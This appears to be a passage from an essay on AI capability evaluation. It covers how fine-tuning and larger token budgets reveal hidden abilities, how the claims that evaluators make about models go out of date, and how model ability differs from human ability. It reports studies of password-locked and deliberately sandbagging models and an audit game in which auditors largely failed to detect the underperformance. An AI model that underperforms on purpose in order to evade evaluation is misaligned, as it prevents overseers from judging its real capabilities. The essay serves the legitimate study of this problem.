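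A more useful limit for her purpose depends on how much data and money it takes to get X from M compared with getting it without M. Suppose a group needs 500 worked solutions and $10,000 of computing to get M to solve 71 tasks, and could get the same score from a free public model with 600 solutions and $12,000. Stealing M would save the group very little. If the public model needed 50,000 solutions, M's weights would be well worth stealing. OpenAI made this kind of comparison between gpt-oss and other open-weight models. Like any measure of uplift, this comparison can make each of several dangerous models look harmless beside the others, so a developer should also report the score itself.

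The elicitation also requires the worked solutions. People who can write 500 good exploits already have much of the skill they would get from M, although M could then work faster than they do and on more targets at once. A novice could not write the solutions and would have to find them somewhere. An evaluator who reports the score of 71 should therefore say who wrote the solutions, how long it took and whether similar ones are already public.

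## Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or creates one

Fine-tuning on 500 worked solutions raised M's score from 48 tasks in row C to 71 in row D. The higher score shows what M could do in row C only if the training uncovered a skill M already had. If the solutions taught M the skill, 48 was a fair score for M in row C.

The answer affects how many people could get the higher score. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability with very little data and computing. Teaching a new ability takes more information, so the barrier is higher and more predictable. If M already had the skill, five solutions might have worked as well as 500. The evaluators would also need to find out why M had not used the skill in row C.

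### Whether row D tests the same model

Because Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its architecture and weights, they see no difference in kind between fine-tuning M and training a new model that starts from M's weights. On their view, the score of 71 belongs to a second model, but it can still be indirect evidence about the first. If the second model succeeds after very little training compared with the first model's original training, that is some reason to think the first already had the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the amount of computing this training takes might measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

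But counting models doesn't settle the dispute, because developers can do much the same training without changing the weights. Redwood Research notes that they can fine-tune a *soft prompt*, a list of numbers that goes into the model along with the text. Suppose M's evaluators had used their 500 solutions to train a soft prompt. By Harding and Sharadin's convention, M would then be the same model in new circumstances, and its successes would count as its own. Yet the soft prompt might contain much of what was learned from the solutions.

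A better starting point is the distinction between prompts in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024). A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt would lead it to do so, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself supply the capability. For translating French words into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not. The paper's definition leaves out fine-tuning, but the dispute about row D can be put in the same terms, as whether the 500 solutions were more like the instruction or more like the dictionary.

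### Four signs that the ability was already there

People who think that fine-tuning revealed an ability usually point to one or more of these signs:

- **Little data.** A few examples were enough.
- **Little computing.** The training was short compared with the original training.
- **A small change to the weights.** Only a few numbers changed, or none of them changed by much. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, count a capability as latent if a similar prompt, or a nearby set of weights, would make the behaviour reasonably likely. They offer this as a heuristic and invite improvements.
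- **Transfer.** Training on some tasks also improved results on tasks that the examples did not cover.

An ability that takes little data or computing to fine-tune, or that transfers to new examples, was not necessarily there before. Little data may only indicate a quick learner. An experienced card player may pick up a new game after having one hand explained, although she couldn't play it that morning. Little computing isn't conclusive either, because a small change to the weights can store a new fact, such as a telephone number. As for transfer, a child who learns long division from ten examples can then divide other numbers, but the lesson still taught her to divide.

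The signs can also disagree. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained several models on a single transcript of a won game of tic-tac-toe, and most of them then won almost every game. Needing so little data suggests that they could already play well. But the opponent was a program that always gave the same replies, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the transcript. Taylor and colleagues also tested one of the models on other tasks and found no significant gains from this training. These two facts suggest that the transcript gave the models the winning moves rather than revealing an ability they already had.

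### Models with a known hidden ability

The four signs would be easier to judge if researchers knew in advance whether a model had the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues arranged this in 2024 by training *password-locked models*, the kind mentioned earlier that show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. Without the password, these models performed like a much weaker model. The researchers could measure performance with the password, so they knew exactly how much fine-tuning had to recover without it.

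The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters and four tasks: writing code, solving maths problems, explaining the error in a piece of code, and answering multiple-choice questions. In the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while the multiple-choice task took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full written answer contains more information than a single letter and is harder to memorize. The number of examples needed can therefore differ a hundredfold between two abilities that are both certainly present.

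The quality of the demonstrations mattered too. Locked models trained on demonstrations from a mediocre model ended up better than that model but often far below their own hidden level, however many demonstrations they received. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of one of Anthropic's 2024 evaluations, which fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

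They also trained the locked models on answers from the weak model that the locked models had learned to imitate. This slightly raised the number of correct answers on two of the four tasks, although one would expect it to have no effect or to strengthen the lock. Poor answers are unlikely to have taught the models to give good ones, so the gain is easier to explain as an ability the models already had. This inference isn't certain, because a learner can sometimes do better than its teacher if the teacher's errors are random and cancel out.

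Training on one branch of mathematics restored performance on the others, and training on code helped with maths. The gains carried over even when each domain had its own password, although these locks were weaker to begin with. Training on a domain that had never been locked was much less effective.

Fine-tuning may have removed the locks only because fine-tuning had installed them. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained some very small models from scratch on a toy task, applying a series of simple functions to four digits. Some of these models had the lock from the beginning. Fine-tuning still unlocked them, but it needed two to four times as much data as it did for models that had received the lock later.

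Real hidden abilities may still be harder to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models specifically to do the tasks well when given the password, so the skill was unusually easy to recover. Later work has used models whose hidden abilities are harder to bring out. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 comparison of elicitation methods, found that only fine-tuning recovered the hidden capability of its more difficult models for code generation, although prompting could work on multiple-choice questions.

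### Measuring what the training supplied

If the number of examples is a poor measure, the amount of information in them might be a better one. Donoway and colleagues define a quantity for this, the *excess description length* (EDL). It relies on the idea that a correct answer to which a model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. An answer that the model was sure of costs nothing, and one to which it gave a 50% chance costs one bit. For n training examples,

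EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L).

Here ℓ₁ is the model's loss on the first answer before training on it, ℓ₂ is its loss on the second answer after training only on the first, and so on. L is the average loss on answers to new questions once training is complete. The sum therefore measures how much worse, in total, the model did on the training examples when it first saw them than the finished model does on new ones.

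Suppose two models start out guessing on questions with four options. Each gives the right answer a 25% probability, which is a loss of 2 bits. After training on the same 500 examples, both give the right answer a 90% probability, a loss of about 0.15 bits. One model reaches that loss after the first example, so its EDL is about 1.85 bits. The other model's loss falls steadily over all 500 examples, so its EDL is about 460 bits. Their final scores are the same, but the slower model gained about 250 times as much information from the training. If the labels were random, they wouldn't help with new questions, and the expected EDL would be zero.

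Donoway and colleagues use a simple case to explain how one example can change so much. A correct response to "What is 2 + 2?" might be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If a model can already produce all three, one example is enough to select the kind the user wants, and the example doesn't have to teach the skill behind it.

EDL also handles some cases where counting examples is misleading. A model can learn a random ten-digit number from one example, but that example gives it about 33 bits of new information. A long transcript can contain far more, so one demonstration may provide a little information or a lot.

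The measurements fit this picture. According to *Bits That Count*, a 2026 study that uses EDL, bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model without that ability to perform comparably. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance. The pattern held for several model families and for tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. Controlled experiments in the study traced the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

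*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits how many weights fine-tuning can change, rather than limiting the data. Training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and the fully fine-tuned one, though some results were lower. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of the gap. If each parameter takes up 16 bits, 100 of them can hold at most 1,600 bits, or about 200 characters of plain text. Instructions for reasoning through science problems seem unlikely to fit in that space, so most of the skill must have been in the other weights.

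Some of an early gain may also come from learning the format of the answers. A model that knows the answer but doesn't put it where the scoring program looks for it will score badly until it has seen an example or two. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend measuring only the part of the output that contains the answer. Their measure, EDL, also depends on the training method, so a different learning rate can give a different result for the same model and data. They consider this desirable because some methods extract information more efficiently, but it means that EDL isn't a property of the model and the task alone.

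The measure also doesn't determine how many bits count as few. Suppose a model solves a type of equation perfectly except that it always gets the sign wrong, so one bit would correct it. Some people would say that the model could already solve the equations, and others that it could nearly solve them. I doubt it matters much who is right, since both would predict that the next person who tries to get the model to solve them will succeed with very little effort.

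### When training supplies no solutions

Reinforcement learning may seem to avoid the dictionary problem. The model produces its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Since nobody shows the model a solution, one might infer that it could already do, if only rarely, anything it can do after training.

Greenblatt and colleagues' results support part of this. In one method, a locked model wrote 640 answers in each round and then trained on the best 64. This often recovered most of the hidden performance on the coding tasks. It worked badly on maths when the locked model's visible performance was so poor that it gave hardly any correct answers to reward, and it failed completely for a model that produced tokens at random. The method struggles in these cases because a round may contain no correct answers. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a round of 640 has a 47%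 chance of containing at least one success, but if one in a million succeeds, the chance is about 0.06%.

In 2025, Yue and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning had mostly made the reasoning models of the time more likely to solve problems they could already solve. With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more maths and coding problems than their *base models* (the same models before this training). With many attempts, often hundreds, the base models caught up and then solved more. These results suggest that the training made the models more reliable but somewhat narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

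*ProRL*, a paper published by NVIDIA researchers the same year, reached a different conclusion. After much longer training on a wider range of tasks, a small model solved some problems that its base model had failed on every attempt. This doesn't quite prove that the ability was new, because a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 8% of the time.

The two results are compatible. Reinforcement learning has to start from something the model already does occasionally, but it can build on that. Once a model solves easy problems dependably, it may begin to solve slightly harder ones by accident, and the training can reward those solutions too. After enough rounds, it may do things that the base model would not have done in a million attempts. People learn to juggle in much the same way, and we wouldn't say they could juggle before they practised. So a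 model finding its own solutions does not show that it had the ability at the start. Success after short training is better evidence of that than success after long training, and the best evidence is that the base model sometimes succeeds within a number of attempts that a user could realistically make.

### Models that hold back

Whether training reveals or creates an ability matters most when evaluators suspect sandbagging, because then they want to know what the model could have done on the original test. Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organization FAR.AI and Anthropic, studied this with a game between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not, but they had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. The second team had to work out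 which models were sandbagging.

After 160 hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, it had classified one of the five models correctly. It then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two and a half right on average.

The team found it easier to restore hidden performance than to identify which models were sandbagging. Fine-tuning on one correct transcript from the relevant test restored the performance of both Cedar and Oak, although the Oak result comes from a later analysis because the team ran out of time to try it. But models that weren't sandbagging also improved. One gained 10 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. An improvement after training therefore doesn't show that a model was sandbagging,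 because the prompt may have been poor or the model may have learned something.

Cedar, a model that held back on many tests, provides some of the clearest evidence that training can reveal an ability. After training on one answer to a science question, it also improved by 17% on a set of hacking challenges and by 41% at tic-tac-toe, where it reached a perfect score. The models that trained on a won game could have copied its moves, but a science answer contains no moves to copy, so Cedar must already have been able to play.

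Oak's case is harder to judge. It held back on only one test, the hacking challenges. One demonstration from that test raised its score by about 35 points, whereas training on other tests didn't raise it at all. A gain from so little data suggests that the ability was hidden, but the lack of transfer suggests that training created it. Oak scored 13 points higher with the password, so at least that much was hidden. The demonstration may have produced the other 22 points or so by teaching Oak something new, or by bringing out a skill that the password didn't. Some of the gain may also be luck, since the method keeps whichever stage of training scores highest on the test.

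Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not restore performance on any test, although earlier studies had found that it could. So an evaluator can't assume that a helpful-only version, like the one in row B, is performing as well as it can.

Other researchers have recovered hidden performance without training the model on any solutions. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, worked with eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They adjusted the models' internal activity at a few points while the models answered, without changing the weights. This recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. Random adjustments of the same size recovered nothing.

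The adjustment was the same for every question, so it could not have contained the answers. In one test, Le and colleagues derived it from school science questions, and it then recovered knowledge of hazardous subjects that the model had been withholding. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to ruling out the possibility that the model was taught something new. However, the method needs examples of the model performing honestly, which the researchers could get because they had built the models. It was also less reliable for writing code, and it failed on models with a stronger protection that disrupts their internal activity each time they run.

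The type of training also matters. Jang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning failed to restore the performance of models that researchers had trained to hold back on biosecurity and AI research tasks, while supervised training on examples quickly succeeded. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) still describes supervised fine-tuning as the most widely adopted approach. But it only works if someone can supply correct examples, and there may be none for open-ended research or for tasks that no person can do.

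In all these studies, people had trained the models to underperform, and Taylor and colleagues also worry that a model sandbagging of its own accord might be different. They still recommend that developers routinely train models on the tasks in a dangerous-capability test, to remove any sandbagging before measuring performance. Developers will then sometimes credit a model with a skill it gained only from that training, but in a safety test this is usually a better mistake than missing a skill the model already had.

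### Finding out about M

The number of examples has been the least reliable of the four signs. Revealing abilities that were certainly present took anywhere from one example to several hundred, and one example was also enough for a model to win at tic-tac-toe by copying. We can learn little from the experiments about the amount of computing as a separate sign. Transfer is good evidence of an existing ability when it occurs, particularly between tasks as different as Cedar's, but Oak shows that its absence proves little.

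The evidence favours asking how much of the skill the training could have supplied. This can be measured in bits of information or in the number of parameters changed, and low values suggest that fine-tuning revealed an ability the model already had. The case for this is strongest when the training material contains none of the skill.

To find out which of the remaining signs is most reliable, researchers could train two models from scratch on the same data, but add material on exploiting software flaws to only one model's data. They would then lock that model's skill so that both started with the same score. Next, they would fine-tune copies of each on 1, 5, 50 and 500 worked solutions, with different limits on how many parameters could change, and test them on types of flaw that the solutions didn't cover. The best sign would be the one that most often identified the model with the hidden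 skill. *Bits That Count* reports controlled experiments on prior knowledge, but for ordinary tasks. A long task with many parts, such as writing an exploit, might not follow the same pattern, because a model could be able to do most of the parts and still need to learn how to combine them.

M's evaluators could run an easier test by fine-tuning two copies of M as it was in row C. One copy would train on five of the worked solutions, and the other on 500 solutions to unrelated programming problems, such as sorting tables of data, set out in the same way. Suppose the copy trained on unrelated problems solved 60 tasks, the copy trained on five worked solutions solved 63, and the original row D model solved 71. Then training that contained no exploits would account for 12 of the 23 additional tasks. M would very probably have had the skill for those 12 already, and a total of 60 tasks is above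 the developer's mark of 50. M solved the last 8 tasks only after training on hundreds of worked solutions, so it may have learned how to do them from that training.

If M still scored 48 after training on the unrelated problems, and its score rose only slowly as the evaluators added real solutions, teaching would be the better explanation. The developer could then fairly report that M in row C was unable to solve 50 tasks, but it would have to add that a thief with 500 solutions could change that.

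## How long a finding of inability lasts

Suppose M's evaluators write in March that M, in the set-up of row C, cannot solve as many as 50 of the 100 tasks. In December someone gets it to solve 55. Whether the March finding was wrong depends on how they did it.

Suppose evaluators reported in March that model M scored 48 and could not solve 50 tasks, and another team later got it to solve 55. If the team fine-tuned M, they have a new model, by the convention that identifies a model with its weights. The finding is still true of the old weights, and the new weights have to be tested separately. If the team used scaffolding that a programmer wrote in the autumn, the weights are the same but the circumstances have changed. The finding was true in March, when nobody could have got M to solve 50 tasks, but it is now out of date. If the team used a prompt that any user could have typed in March,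 M could already solve 55 tasks at that time, and the evaluators missed it. It is still true that M scored 48 in the evaluators' set-up, but the claim that users could not get it to solve 50 was false from the start.

An evaluator can tell a false finding from an outdated one by asking whether the people it was about could have used the new method on the day of the test. The answer may differ between groups. Suppose the December user spent 20 times as much on computation for each task. A well-funded gang could have paid for that in March, but a student could not. The December result then shows that the finding was false for the gang. If prices have since fallen enough that the student can afford the method, the finding is only out of date for the student.

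Circumstances also include the other models available. By December, a user may have a second model that plans each attack and gives M the steps M can do, much as OpenAI's agents helped one another in July 2026.

An ability claim has two dates, one for when the model has the ability and one for when it would do the task. An official who approves a release for a year based on the March finding is therefore also forecasting that the model will remain unable to do the task throughout that year. The December result shows that this forecast was false, even if the evaluators made no mistake.

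Cautiously worded findings stay accurate for longer. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said only that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It therefore had nothing to withdraw when further evaluations led it to conclude, a few weeks later, that the model had them. An announcement in August that Astra lacked these capabilities would probably have been false when it was made, not just out of date later.

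### Enhancements converted into training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much a finished model can improve. It reviews *post-training enhancements*, techniques applied to a model after its original training, and sorts them into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on new data changes the model's weights, and teaching a model to use a tool often does too.

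Gains on a maths test and a reading test are hard to compare, so Davidson and colleagues converted each into a *compute-equivalent gain*:

CEG = C′/C

C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation needed to train a model that performs as well without the enhancement. For example, GPT-3.5 with a scaffold called LATS, which explores and revises many partial solutions, solved more programming problems than GPT-4 did with a few worked examples in its prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much computation to train as GPT-3.5, so the scaffold's gain was more than 10. The scaffold also made each answer about 80 times as expensive.

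Most of the surveyed enhancements had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Where fine-tuning was involved, it typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so many people could afford to improve a model that only a few companies could afford to train.

The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and relied on papers whose authors had reason to choose flattering benchmarks. A high figure can also mean that extra training hardly helps on a particular test. They estimated 1.2 million for a fine-tuned maths model that also took a majority vote among its answers, and warned that such numbers seemed implausible. The conversion fails altogether for many agents, because no amount of training lets a bare model run code or browse the web, so C′ doesn't exist. Most importantly for how long a finding lasts, they did not measure how fast enhancements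 improve from year to year. They left that to future work and noted that it would help in designing safety buffers.

### Performance as a function of computation spent

Better data now exist for one kind of change, a larger *token budget*, which is the limit on how much a model may read and write during one attempt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They kept the weights and scaffold fixed and let each attempt run far beyond the usual limits. When a model's working text grew too long, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. The models could also submit up to 999 answers.

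The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, over the largest budget that published tests typically use. The last column converts this gain to the gain for ten times as many tokens, assuming that multiplying the budget by the same factor always brings the same gain.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.67 | 11.7 |
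| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.87 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.26 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.27 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.32 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench was small, but the budget grew by only about a third, and all six models were still improving when the tokens ran out. On HealthBench, by contrast, even 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference. The figures are averages over models that differed a good deal, and the FrontierMath result, which had a spread of 11 points either way, is based on 12 problems.

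Resubmitting answers raised scores on every benchmark by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 9 points without feedback and 25 with feedback from the scaffold on whether each answer was right. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as solved if any submission is correct, which would overstate the ability of a model whose user can't tell right answers from wrong ones. An attacker usually can tell, because they can see whether an exploit works.

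Models do much better on cyber tasks when they have larger token budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security firm Irregular in March 2026, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A 50-million-token run cost about $10 on average. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% from raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens in simulated attacks on whole networks, with no technical skill needed from the person running the model.

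AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) expresses the effect as a *time horizon*. Here that means the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. One recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the hardest ones first. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

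Anyone with the money could have obtained these gains on the day of the test. A report that a model "cannot" do a two-hour task, based on a test limited to 2.5 million tokens, would therefore be false for most attackers. AISI keeps that limit in some of its tests because without it, the latest models succeed so often that their horizons are impossible to calculate. The limit makes models comparable, but the resulting numbers are poor evidence of inability.

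A larger budget doesn't always help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the challenges it failed in *Cybench*, a set of hacking challenges. Raising the limit substantially made almost no difference, so reaching a limit doesn't show that the limit caused the failure. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that more spending did raise success on Cybench, though unevenly, but that the most expensive runs on a test of defensive security work were not necessarily the best. AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. A finding that an older or weaker model can't do something is therefore likely to hold under a bigger budget, but the same finding about a leading model may not.

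New scaffolding can improve results even when the token budget stays the same. *Stateless Language Agents* (October 2026) describes a scaffold for long research tasks that beat the strongest earlier method by an average of 4.95 points on four software projects, using the same coding agents and token budgets. It was behind on all four after a quarter of the budget, so an evaluator who tested it only with a short run would have concluded that nothing had changed.

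### A margin for M

M solved 48 tasks in row C, two short of the developer's level of concern. Estimating how far below 50 the score would have to be for the finding to last a year requires an assumption about what will change, because none of these studies gives a yearly rate of improvement for a fixed model. Suppose that by next March falling prices let users use ten times as many tokens on each attempt, that better scaffolding adds 5 points, as in *Stateless Language Agents*, and that the two gains add up.

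The table uses three rates for the tokens. The cyber rate comes from AISI's example, in which multiplying the budget by 25 adds 25 points, or about 18 points for each tenfold increase.

| If M's tasks respond like | Gain over the year | Highest score that would stay below 50 | Extra budget that takes M from 48 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1 + 5 = 6 | 43 | 100 times |
| FrontierMath | 12 + 5 = 17 | 32 | 1.5 times |
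| AISI's cyber example | 18 + 5 = 23 | 26 | 1.3 times |

M's tasks are hacking tasks, so the last row gives the best guess. The developer would have to treat any score above 26 as a warning, and M's score is far above that. At this rate, M would reach 50 with 30% more tokens and no new scaffolding, which some of its users could probably afford already. In that case, "M cannot solve 50 tasks" was already false for those users when the evaluators wrote it.

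The calculation is crude. The scaffolding figure comes from software projects rather than hacking, and in the invented step from D to E, scaffolding added 12 tasks in a year. Gains shrink as a score approaches 100. With 100 tasks, sampling error could move the score by up to 10 points in either direction. The scoring may already include some of the margin. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of its attempts and a threshold as met if it passed half of the tasks. Anthropic described these low marks as a buffer.

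A wide margin also means the developer will restrict some models that would never have reached 50. Evaluators can avoid much of this by testing now with the budget that users are likely to have in a year. At AISI's average cost, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would come to roughly $10,000. If the score stops rising well before the tokens run out, the evaluators can drop most of the allowance for larger budgets and keep the one for methods not yet invented.

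### Testing again

A developer that can repeat its tests needs only enough margin to last until the next test. Redwood Research, citing earlier work by Clymer, suggests treating a changing deployment as a series of *stationary* ones, in which the model and its environment stay fixed. Evaluators describe present conditions conservatively, test the model under them, and test again when scaffolding or post-training methods improve. If the result is worse than before, the developer can add a filter, restrict access or withdraw the model.

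If M gained 23 points evenly over a year, it would gain about 2 a month. Testing every six months would then require a margin of about 12 points, and M's actual margin would be gone in a month. But improvements don't arrive evenly. One new scaffold can add several points at once, which is a reason to test after important advances as well as on fixed dates.

This arrangement depends on the weights staying on the developer's servers. Once the weights are public, other people keep changing the conditions under which the model runs, often in private, so the developer can no longer describe those conditions or keep them fixed. Retesting may still show that the model has become dangerous, but the developer can't withdraw it. The result would mainly help other people, such as companies that need to fix their software before someone attacks it. Theft of the weights has the same effect, except that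 the developer may not know about it.

Before publishing weights, then, a developer has to rely on a forecast that covers every later enhancement. The forecast has to hold only until other public models can do the same things as cheaply, because after that the published weights add little to the danger. In a fast-moving field that might take a year or two, but even one year required a margin of 23 points for M.

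### Time in the safety frameworks

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months on all of the company's public models and some internal ones. The report must describe the evidence about each model's capabilities, but the policy sets no maximum age for a test result. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed.

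Anthropic's earlier policies relied more on margins. The original one included a "6x scaling buffer", but in 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer and that its methods could not confidently make such predictions. If the factor of six refers to training computation, many of the single enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed would have used up most or all of it. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because it did not want evaluators to rush their elicitation. A hurried test is more likely to miss an ability, but a longer interval gives other people more time to find one. The 2025 version asked only that a model be, in Anthropic's words, "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which leaves open how far.

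OpenAI relies more on continued testing. AI Lab Watch reports that the company's Preparedness Framework combines automated evaluations with less frequent in-depth ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, says that risk assessment "may" take place after deployment and may draw on outside research and monitoring of released models. This allows OpenAI to retest a model when someone publishes a better scaffold, but doesn't require it to. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter requirement during development, under which a company would need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

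According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers who sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) carry out lighter evaluations at set points in development, do a full assessment before the model goes on the market, and monitor it afterwards. Another law firm, BCLP, says the Code requires a risk assessment at least every 12 months, or sooner if there is concern that the developer's framework is inadequate or that the developer isn't following it.

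Most of the specific triggers in these documents concern new models or further training. A new scaffold for a model already on sale would be noticed at the next scheduled assessment, or earlier if someone's monitoring picked it up. In a call for research proposals that closed in April 2025, the funder Open Philanthropy listed an open question about which advances in post-training enhancement should lead developers to retest a deployed model, and how anyone would reliably know that such an advance had happened. Keeping a fixed set of tasks like M's 100, and running each widely used new scaffold on them with a large token budget, would partly answer this. If the score rose by more than a few points, that would be a reason to repeat the full evaluation before the scheduled date.

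## How human ability differs from model capability

Philosophers developed most of these accounts of ability by thinking about people, such as builders, pianists, golfers and a man who can't touch red candy. Applying the accounts to model M assumes that a model can have abilities, which some philosophers would deny. It also assumes that M resembles a person in the ways that matter to an ability claim, and in several of those ways it doesn't.

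### Whether a model can have abilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses *power* for any possibility that lies in a thing or a person, and counts a power as an ability only if it relates an agent to an action. A glass has the disposition to break when struck, but it has no abilities because it isn't an agent. Speaking French is an action, so a person can have the ability to do it, but understanding a French sentence usually isn't an action, so the power to understand one usually isn't an ability. By this standard, M is able to write exploits only if M is an agent and writing an exploit is one of its actions.

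One reason to be this strict is that "Rachel is able to speak Mandarin" normally implies that it is up to Rachel whether she speaks it, so we can ask her to interpret and blame her if she won't. We don't draw these conclusions about a glass. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, whom the encyclopedia quotes, thought that people misapply active verbs even when they say that the wind blows.

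Harding and Sharadin assume that present language models are not agents, but they still describe them as able to do things. They point out that people already speak this way about instruments and organs. For example, physicists hoped that a detector at the Large Hadron Collider would be able to detect the Higgs boson. They also think that a theory of model capability can borrow from theories of human ability before philosophers agree on which is right. Their definition would still apply to a model that turned out to be an agent.

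Ordinary usage is weak evidence, since people also say that the sun rises when in fact the Earth turns. Voudouris and colleagues provide a firmer basis by treating capabilities as dispositions, because a disposition doesn't need an agent. They require that features of the system and its context together cause the behaviour, that the disposition comes in degrees, and that different systems can be compared. M meets all three requirements. Its weights and the task together cause the exploit, it succeeds more often on some tasks than on others, and evaluators can compare it with other models.

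For an evaluator, the dispute is mostly about a word. The encyclopedia itself describes the line between agents and other things as contentious and vague. Someone who accepts its definition can say that M is disposed to produce working exploits when it has tools, but she must still give the dates and circumstances. She shouldn't infer that M could choose to do otherwise, or that it deserves blame.

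### Differences that change an ability claim

A person who takes lessons remains the same person, so "Ana can't speak Finnish" may be true in March and false in December. If a developer retrains a model, the result may count as a different model, and claims made before and after retraining would then be about different models. Both kinds of claim need a date, but a claim about a model also needs a version, particularly if the developer keeps the same product name.

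Nobody can test a person twice from exactly the same state. A chess player who fails a puzzle and solves it an hour later may have thought about it in between. Evaluators can start a model thousands of times from the same weights and prompt, with no memory of earlier runs. The evaluator METR does this six times per task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5, a model from 2025, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A single run of each task would have shown only that the agent succeeded about half the time.

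Ten fresh runs of a model are more like ten people with identical training who each try once than like one person who tries ten times, because a person learns from her failures. M's result of 48 tasks in row C, with ten attempts at each, would therefore look too good next to the score of one programmer who had one attempt. If one copy of M can exploit a flaw, so can every other copy in the same circumstances, and thousands of users could run copies on the same day. The copies also tend to share weaknesses, so ten of them checking one another's work are less useful than ten people with different training doing the same.

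Models can be sensitive to wording in ways that people aren't, as Jo and Wilson found when they rephrased benchmark questions. People misread badly worded questions too, but someone who can add 23 and 34 will rarely fail because the question has "plus" instead of "+". A claim about what a model can do therefore has to include the prompts, while "when asked in English" is usually precise enough for a claim about a person.

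People tire, so a surgeon who says she can perform an operation doesn't mean she can do it after 30 hours without sleep. M's weights are the same after a million runs, although one long run may produce more text than M can process at once. People also improve with practice, even during a test. M keeps nothing from one run to the next unless the scaffolding saves notes or somebody trains it on the results.

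Most adults also know roughly what they can do, so asking them is often the easiest way to find out. If a stranger on a boat says she can't swim, we give her a life jacket without testing her. A model's statements about its own abilities are poor evidence, so evaluators have to run the test. If M outputs "I can't run code", the sentence may only reflect its training, and it may be false because the developer has since added a tool.

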